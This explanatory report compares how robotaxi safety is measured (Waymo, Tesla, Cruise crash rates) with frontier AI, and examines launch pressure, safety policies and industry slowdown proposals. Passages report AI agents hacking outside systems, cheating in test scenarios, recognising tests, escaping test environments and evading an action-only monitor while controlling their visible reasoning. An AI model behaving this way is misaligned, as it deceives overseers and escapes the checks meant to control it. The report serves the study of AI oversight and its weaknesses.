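A suicide, like a car crash, is a physical event, and the family notices at once, but the cause may remain in dispute for years. In the break-ins, by contrast, some victims noticed nothing, but once Anthropic looked, it could follow Claude's actions command by command. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI knew which update had gone wrong and when, but nobody knows how many people quarrelled with their families or stopped their medication because of it.

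A quick rollback helps most when the harm is obvious and the model is in public use. It limited the GPT-4o update to a few days. It couldn't help Hugging Face, because the damage came from a test inside the company, and it can't help much when evidence of harm takes years to appear.

A careless company falls behind only if others can tell it apart from its rivals. That is hard to do from the break-ins, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had them. OpenAI had the most serious one and also faces the most prominent lawsuits, yet its reported weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. It might have grown faster with a better record, but it has not fallen behind as Cruise did.

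## Crash rates per mile and the lack of an equivalent for AI

Outsiders can tell a careful robotaxi company from a careless one by dividing its crashes of a defined severity by the miles driven, then comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. The miles are the exposure, the amount of use over which researchers count harm. Frontier AI has no comparable rate.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

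NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting rule doesn't cover mileage, but Waymo publishes its own mileage figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had about 183 crashes in which somebody reported an injury, or 0.67 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places was 3.77 per million miles.

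| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that others caused. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but assume the human rate is exact. Because there were only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result considerably, and the true reduction might be as low as 85 percent.

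The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues. The biggest improvement over human drivers was at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* notes that Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

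To make the comparison fair, the researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the about 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Comparisons can also go wrong by mixing up the number of crashes with the number of cars that crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate has to be calculated the same way. Otherwise a fleet that drives as well as people will look up to twice as dangerous.

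### What an outside check found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) tested Waymo's claim differently. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. After they removed incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, 736 remained. They judged only 22 percent of those worth reporting, even counting the doubtful cases.

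Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

This addresses much of the worry about a company assessing its own safety, but the mileage still came from Waymo. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16 percent of the rest.

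The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than who wrote the study. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurers' study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest presumably comes from geography, since the insurers' benchmark covers the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo's concentrates on the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 47 percent below that of human drivers, instead of the 90 percent it reports for the city.

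Empty cars complicate the comparison too. Nearly half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. But empty cars also add miles without carrying passengers. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, so the company drives about 1.9 miles there for each mile with a passenger. If that ratio held everywhere, Waymo would have about 66 percent fewer injury crashes per passenger-carrying mile than human drivers have per mile of driving.

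Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the human standard is far too low. Average human driving includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so beating it doesn't make a car safe, as Teoh and colleagues also point out. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, did compare Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those models and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

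Critics also say that Waymo's cars drive on easier roads. The cars keep to city streets that the company has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026), and none of the five areas gets much snow. We therefore can't infer much from the results about how a Waymo would do in a Minnesota winter.

Crash rates also leave out the behaviour that has caused Waymo the most trouble with regulators, so a company could have the best crash rate in the country and still deserve to lose a permit. Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, but those incidents don't count because the comparison covers only surface streets and the cars hit nobody. Passing a stopped school bus or holding up an ambulance doesn't count either.

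### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. Suppose that human drivers cause r deaths per mile. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is no worse, the fleet has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 5 percent:

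n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r.

At the usual death rate r of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles. RAND, a research institute, made this calculation in 2016, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarizes it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it must have passed 275 million in total in early July. At that pace, it would have driven roughly 350 million by the start of December.

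But people had died in crashes involving its cars over those miles. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly. But the death rate for human drivers includes people who die in stationary traffic, so a fair comparison has to include these two deaths.

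Each fatal crash raises the number of miles needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for fleets with up to ten of them. A standard calculation for small counts gives these distances:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed if the human rate is 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed if it is 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
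| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The 2.2 figure comes from Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers. It is higher partly because it leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile, and partly because it counts every car in a fatal crash. That makes it the better match for Waymo. If Waymo has had only two fatal crashes, it has already passed the test based on 2.2, but at its current quarterly mileage it won't pass the one based on 1.09 until about the end of 2027. Whether Waymo has shown it is no deadlier than human drivers therefore depends on which figure one uses. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately.

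It takes much longer to show that a fleet is better than human drivers than to show that it is no worse. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles.

Researchers therefore rely on more common events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are frequent enough to give statistical results after fewer miles. This approach assumes that a fleet with few minor crashes will also have few deadly ones, which is plausible for ordinary driving mistakes but less so for a rare design fault. For example, Uber's rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable might have caused no trouble in years of ordinary driving.

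### Eight Cybercab crashes

A small crash count means little without mileage, as Tesla's Cybercab shows. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) noted eight reported crashes in the car's first two months of service in Austin. Only four happened in driverless passenger service, with the car moving at about 5 miles per hour or less, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver in the car.

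Nobody outside Tesla knows how far the Cybercabs drove. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, but it combines Cybercabs with Model Ys and gives no mileage. Four crashes would be 40 per million miles if the Cybercabs covered 100,000 miles in passenger service, and four per million if they covered a million. The lower rate looks similar to the human rate, but the human rate leaves out most bumps at walking pace because people don't report them.

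Even if a fleet's mileage were known exactly, four crashes would be too few to estimate its crash rate precisely. The true rate could easily average one crash over the same distance, or ten.

Tesla's older robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported that this was about four times the human rate by Tesla's benchmark and eight times by one based on NHTSA's figures. Both comparisons include all of Tesla's minor crashes but use human rates that omit many minor crashes. If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, it had about three such crashes, or roughly four per million miles. That would be close to the human rate, although Tesla had safety monitors in the cars for most of that time.

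The same fleet had no crashes in June 2026, after 17 in the nine months to March, according to EVWire (2026). One month without a crash doesn't show that its driving improved, because a fleet that averages 1.9 crashes a month will have none in about one month in seven even if its driving stays the same.

### Counting harm from AI

An AI developer would need a harm that people agree on, a measure of use, and a human rate for comparison to publish figures like Waymo's. OpenAI came closest in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week.

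OpenAI knows exactly how much people use ChatGPT, but it counted the distress people brought to the chatbot, and that count doesn't show how often the chatbot made things better or worse. The clinicians who graded the model's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Police officers would rarely disagree about whether an airbag had gone off in a crash, even if they disagreed about who caused it.

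In a test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI found that 91 percent of its new model's replies met its standards. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so the 9 percent that fell short can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people have a bad conversation each week. There is also no human baseline, because nobody has a record of what friends, teachers or crisis-line volunteers say to a comparable group of people, or how often they get it wrong. Researchers could build one by having volunteers answer the same messages, but that would still measure replies and not what happened to the person afterwards.

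Incident databases have the opposite problem, because they collect actual harms but don't measure use. Stanford University's *AI Index* used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, so incidents per user would have roughly halved. That calculation is hardly better than the raw count, since the database also covers faked videos, facial recognition and self-driving cars, not just chatbots. The database also relies heavily on news reports, and more journalists were looking for such stories by 2024.

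### Test scores and real use

Tests solve the problem of exposure because the tester decides how many times to run the model. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security start-up Gray Swan, lists how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

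Differences this large are probably meaningful, and a customer could reasonably use them to choose between models. But the test results aren't rates of cheating in ordinary work. If one real task in 1,000 contains the kind of temptation that Gray Swan built into its scenarios, a model that cheats 8 percent of the time in the tests would cheat on 80 tasks in a million. If one task in ten does, it would cheat on 8,000. Nobody has published how often real tasks contain such temptations.

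Like AI tests, car crash tests don't directly measure harm in actual use. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared its ratings with real accidents and found that drivers of cars rated good in a frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. An AI test could be trusted in the same way if models that did badly on it also caused more harm in use, but someone would have to measure that harm to find out.

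A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did until 2015. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

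Testers have often checked for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this check is getting weaker. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models were more likely than older ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions.

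The institute had asked the models to do these things, so its findings don't show that models hide misconduct on their own. But the findings do make a low cheating rate harder to interpret, because if a model gets better at avoiding detection, testers can catch fewer incidents even though just as many happen. Robotaxi crashes that involve another driver are harder to miss, since that driver knows about the collision.

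### A catastrophe that has never happened

The formula for deaths per mile also shows why experience can't settle the risk of an AI catastrophe. If there have been n years without one, the highest annual risk that is still consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

ChatGPT came out four years ago, and a clean record over four years puts the upper limit on annual risk at 53 percent. The record is therefore consistent with both an annual risk of one in a million and one of one in two. A clean century would lower the limit only to 3 percent.

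Even this is too generous, because it assumes that each year carries the same risk. Waymo's researchers make a similar assumption when they pool miles driven by different versions of the software, but they can check it against new crashes every month. The models of 2023 couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, so their clean record is weak evidence about the risk from models that can. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so any record people can consult will show no such catastrophe.

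Developers and regulators instead test whether a model has the abilities a catastrophe would require, such as the "Critical" level of hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. If a model can't do something even with expert help, it hardly matters whether it would try. This reasoning was reassuring about early chatbots, but it no longer applies once tests show that a model has the ability.

At that point the developer needs a safety case, like the one California requires from robotaxi companies. The developer might argue that a model is unlikely to attempt something terrible, that a monitor would probably notice, and that the computer system would probably contain it. If the chances of failure are 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, and the failures are independent, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. But if any model clever enough to fool the monitor could also break out of the system, the risk is 1 in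 1,000.

Waymo also uses a safety case, not crash statistics, to decide whether its cars are safe enough to deploy. Crash statistics collected after deployment then show whether the safety case was right. An AI developer can check parts of its argument against data, for example by recording how often a monitor misses a planted attack, but it can't check the final risk estimate.

Near misses such as the summer's break-ins also help, because they show how a worse accident could happen. The remaining evidence comes from expert forecasts, but estimates like those in Gan's paper, which range from 5 to 25 percent, vary too widely to be used like a crash rate.

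### Who supplies the mileage

Waymo's case shows that outsiders can test a company's safety claims when its crash and mileage counts are public. The insurers' researchers could do this because the law required Waymo to report its crashes and Waymo chose to publish its mileage. A company with a poor crash rate has a strong reason not to publish its mileage.

Cruise had 38 driverless crashes serious enough to report in 2023, and Waymo had 16. Without comparable mileage, Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile or just drove more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes each company has, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't show how frequent the crashes are. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location. They also warn that reading every crash report by hand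 will soon be impossible as fleets grow.

The same rule could work for some AI harms. An agent's escape from a test environment is fairly easy to define, and developers know how many times they have run their agents. Anthropic, for example, scanned 481 million transcripts when it looked for break-ins. METR's list of 44 incidents would be far more useful if each developer had to publish its number of escapes and runs, and if an outside body could inspect a sample to check the developer's count. For deaths like Adam Raine's, however, a law could force OpenAI to disclose how many conversations about suicide took place, but not how many of the deaths that followed would have happened without ChatGPT.

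## Company targets and promises under competition

Mileage figures can show that one company's cars crash more often than another's, but not whether the company rushed. Evidence of that has to come from what executives and employees wrote or said at the time. They set many ambitious targets but seldom linked a target, or a rival, to a particular safety decision. The effect on safety is documented where someone with inside knowledge made that link, and is only plausible elsewhere.

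### Cruise and Uber

In October 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Kyle Vogt, who took over as Cruise's chief executive soon afterwards, set a goal of $1 billion in revenue in 2025. In September 2022 Vogt promised to open in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days, and Cruise did so on a small scale that December. By July 2023 he was telling investors that a city like San Francisco could absorb several thousand robotaxis. At the time, Cruise had only a few hundred.

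Some Cruise employees thought the company was moving too fast. In May 2022, while the CPUC was deciding whether Cruise could charge fares, an anonymous employee wrote to the commission. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the employee claimed that colleagues generally didn't think Cruise was ready for the public but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected. After the October 2023 accident, insiders told *The New York Times* that Vogt had put speed ahead of safety and wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber had dominated Lyft.

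The Intercept obtained internal Cruise documents that were more specific. Cruise's safety staff had warned that its cars might not take enough extra care around children, and the company kept the cars on the road. Cruise replied that it gave children the highest safety priority. The documents don't explain why it kept the cars running. The Quinn Emanuel lawyers read far more of the company's messages and did not include growth targets in their list of causes, but they were mainly investigating how Cruise had dealt with officials. It is plausible that the targets influenced Cruise's decisions, and several insiders believed they did, but nobody has tied them to a specific decision.

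The evidence about Uber is better. Anthony Levandowski, who ran its self-driving unit until 2017, told Uber's chief executive in a text message that this was a race and that second place was the first loser. The message came out in Waymo's trade-secrets case against Uber. It confirms the undisputed point that Uber's managers were thinking about rivals.

Business Insider later described internal messages from the months before the Tempe crash, when Uber staff were preparing a demonstration ride for the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Product managers wanted no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Within days, engineers were planning to stop the cars from braking hard or swerving on their own. Uber told the NTSB that it had restricted emergency braking because of false alarms. The two explanations are compatible, since sudden braking for no reason would spoil a demonstration. If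 Business Insider's account is right, preparations for Khosrowshahi's ride contributed to the decision to restrict braking.

### Tesla's dates and Waymo's million rides

In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor who could step in if needed. That July, Musk said the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year. In October he said that cars in much of Austin would have no safety monitor by the end of the year. Tesla missed both targets, and first carried passengers without a monitor in January 2026.

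These missed dates are weak evidence against the lesson. Tesla had strong commercial reasons to remove its monitors on time but left them in. However, Musk's dates seem to have had little connection with his engineers' work. According to a California DMV memo, a Tesla engineer told the department in 2021 that Musk's forecasts of full autonomy that year did not match engineering reality. A date that engineers don't believe may not put much pressure on them, although it could persuade drivers to trust the car too much.

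Waymo was in 14 cities by 2 September, as Compton reported, but by mid-November it had still not announced reaching its target of a million weekly rides by the end of 2026. Freeways make long trips faster, which helps sell rides. Waymo returned to freeways in the summer after a software fix, but its cars soon drove into closed lanes again. The target may have influenced the decision to return, or Waymo may simply have believed that the fix worked. When California barred it from freeways in November, seven weeks before the target's deadline, Waymo stopped using them in other states too. No public document connects the target to the decision to return or the decision to stop in other states.

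### Launch dates at Google and OpenAI

Google is the clearest case of a company changing a safety decision because of a rival. By 2021 it had a conversational model, LaMDA, but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about accuracy and its reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard had called it a liar and begged the company not to launch. It also reported that members of a team that reviewed products for ethical risks had concluded Bard was not ready, and that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai told Bloomberg that senior managers had made the decision and had approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards and warnings.

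OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests were sufficient but not done in the best way. Adam Raine's parents allege, but have not yet proved, that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google.

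A 2026 example may be worse. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu does not say whether competition was the reason. On the same day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This comes close to admitting that shareholders' expectations could affect such decisions. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, whose expectations could have the same effect.

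| Company | Pressure | Safety decision | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Revenue and expansion targets | Kept driving despite warnings about children | Insiders' opinions |
| Uber | Demonstration for the chief executive | Restricted hard braking | Internal messages, as reported |
| Tesla | Promise to remove monitors by the end of 2025 | Kept the monitors | None, and the date slipped |
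| Waymo | One million rides a week | Returned to freeways before it had a lasting fix | None |
| Google | ChatGPT's success | Launched Bard against its reviewers' advice | Employees' accounts, partly disputed |
| OpenAI | A fixed launch date for GPT-4o | One week of testing | A tester confirmed the rush |

The evidence therefore supports the lesson that launch dates weaken safety, but nobody has documented a similar effect from a distant revenue target. Uber, Google and OpenAI were each working towards an event a few weeks or months away, and each gave up a precaution that stood in its way. Nothing in these three cases depended on whether the product was a car. A close launch date forces a company to choose between finishing a test and launching on time, while a goal for 2030 leaves time for both. The sample is biased, however, because reporters look for such stories after something has gone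 wrong and seldom hear about launches that companies quietly postponed.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

AI companies have also included provisions about their rivals in their written safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about other developers' releases. Its announcement said that if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements.

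OpenAI attached four conditions. It must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar provision. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

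In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It wrote in the policy that if one careful company paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Google DeepMind likewise warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

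The argument about incremental risk is reasonable for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, refusing to give the same help prevents few attacks. The argument fails for models that might escape their developers' control, because each such model adds a separate danger. If two companies each run an independent 5 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.75 percent, so the second company nearly doubles the risk.

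Such clauses can also lower standards in steps. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10, two careful companies are at 9, and a third releases a model at 4. If both careful companies adopt OpenAI's last condition, they can drop to just above 4. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Under robotaxi permits, by contrast, Waymo's duties to the DMV stay the same however badly Tesla's cars drive.

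### Attempts to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that would come from automating AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

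Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed the open letter within a day. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count from the first evening, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

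OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft.

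On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face break-in could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two would allow enough research to greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three parts. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because they can see a model months before the public does, and Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint breaks down when a rival can speed up unseen.

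The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. These endorsements don't require the laboratories to give anything up until someone sets a pace.

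The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, doesn't set one. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that they agreed on:

- controls on what models can do, during both training and use, including controls against unintended hacking
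- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

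The audits could still help, because a company following the Accord would at least have someone whose job was to raise the alarm. Uber's self-driving unit had no such person. But if a board ignores its auditor, the Accord gives no official the power to stop the model.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He would also let the government block risky training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He calls stopping or pausing AI altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

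### Whether a shared slowdown protects the leaders

Critics pointed to the commercial interests of those asking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He does not want the industry to police itself. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

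Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on the rule. Suppose the leader is six months of work ahead of its closest rival. If a speed limit halves everyone's pace, the rival needs a year to do that work, so the lead doubles. If each company instead has to wait 90 days when it reaches a certain level, the leader waits first and the rival waits later, so the lead is still six months after both have waited. A rule that bound only the leader would shrink the lead. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which will not reassure a smaller competitor.

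Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to develop products more slowly may be breaking it. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need the government's help. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

The car industry's history partly supports their suspicion. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their research on reducing exhaust pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay pollution controls by making sure none of them got ahead of the others. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI companies to share safety standards could similarly delay safety improvements if it discouraged any of them from exceeding the standard.

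None of this shows that Amodei's fears are insincere or that the risks are small. A rule that protects the public can also protect the market leader, as robotaxi permits arguably protect Waymo. The critics' best point is that the companies shouldn't write such rules themselves.

### Stopping alone

Robotaxi leaders have not needed their rivals' agreement to take cars off the road. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in every market in November without waiting for Tesla or Zoox to do the same. A pause need not lose customers for good, since a passenger who takes an Uber this month can return to Waymo next month. Officials can also stop all the companies at once, as China did when it froze permits.

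AI companies also withdraw or withhold products without waiting for competitors to do the same. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026. But they say they cannot slow their research on their own. Robotaxi companies have hardly faced that question, because a car endangers nobody while it stays in the workshop. Waymo's engineers can keep improving its software throughout the freeway ban. The contrast between cautious robotaxi companies and helpless AI companies is therefore partly a contrast between holding back products and slowing research.

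Several developers have held back a finished model, and what happened to them is a partial test of the claim that caution hands the lead to someone else:

| Model | Held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | Two outsiders published a copy in August; OpenAI stayed ahead with GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Google's LaMDA | 2021 to early 2023 | ChatGPT took the market first; Google later caught up to a billion monthly users |
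| Anthropic's first Claude | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | ChatGPT took the market first; Karpf judged Anthropic to be winning by September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, with a similar model on general sale in June | Anthropic was still ahead in September, by Karpf's account |

Google and Anthropic both lost a lot by waiting in 2022, when ChatGPT became the generic name for chatbots. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Unlike Cruise, both companies stayed in the race, and a two-month delay in 2026 did no visible damage. There is good evidence that waiting loses a company customers, but not that it forces the company out of the race. All three companies kept doing research while they waited, so these cases can't show how far a long slowdown in research would set a company back.

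The argument about China concerns this kind of slowdown. If American developers were six months ahead and halved their pace for two years while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the Americans would do one year's work and the Chinese two, so the Chinese would finish six months ahead. A pause of a few weeks, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, would leave most of the lead intact, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would not, unless China slowed too or something else held its companies back.

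Chinese developers have trouble buying the best American chips, and Amodei wants to keep it that way. They also learn from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A follower that depends on copying the leader slows down when the leader does, so the calculation probably exaggerates how fast the lead would disappear.

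In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. If a few months' lead in models would not decide much, American companies have more room to slow down alone than they admit. But if a small lead in automated research quickly becomes a large one, that speed makes losing the lead dangerous and also leaves the winner less time to make its own models safe.
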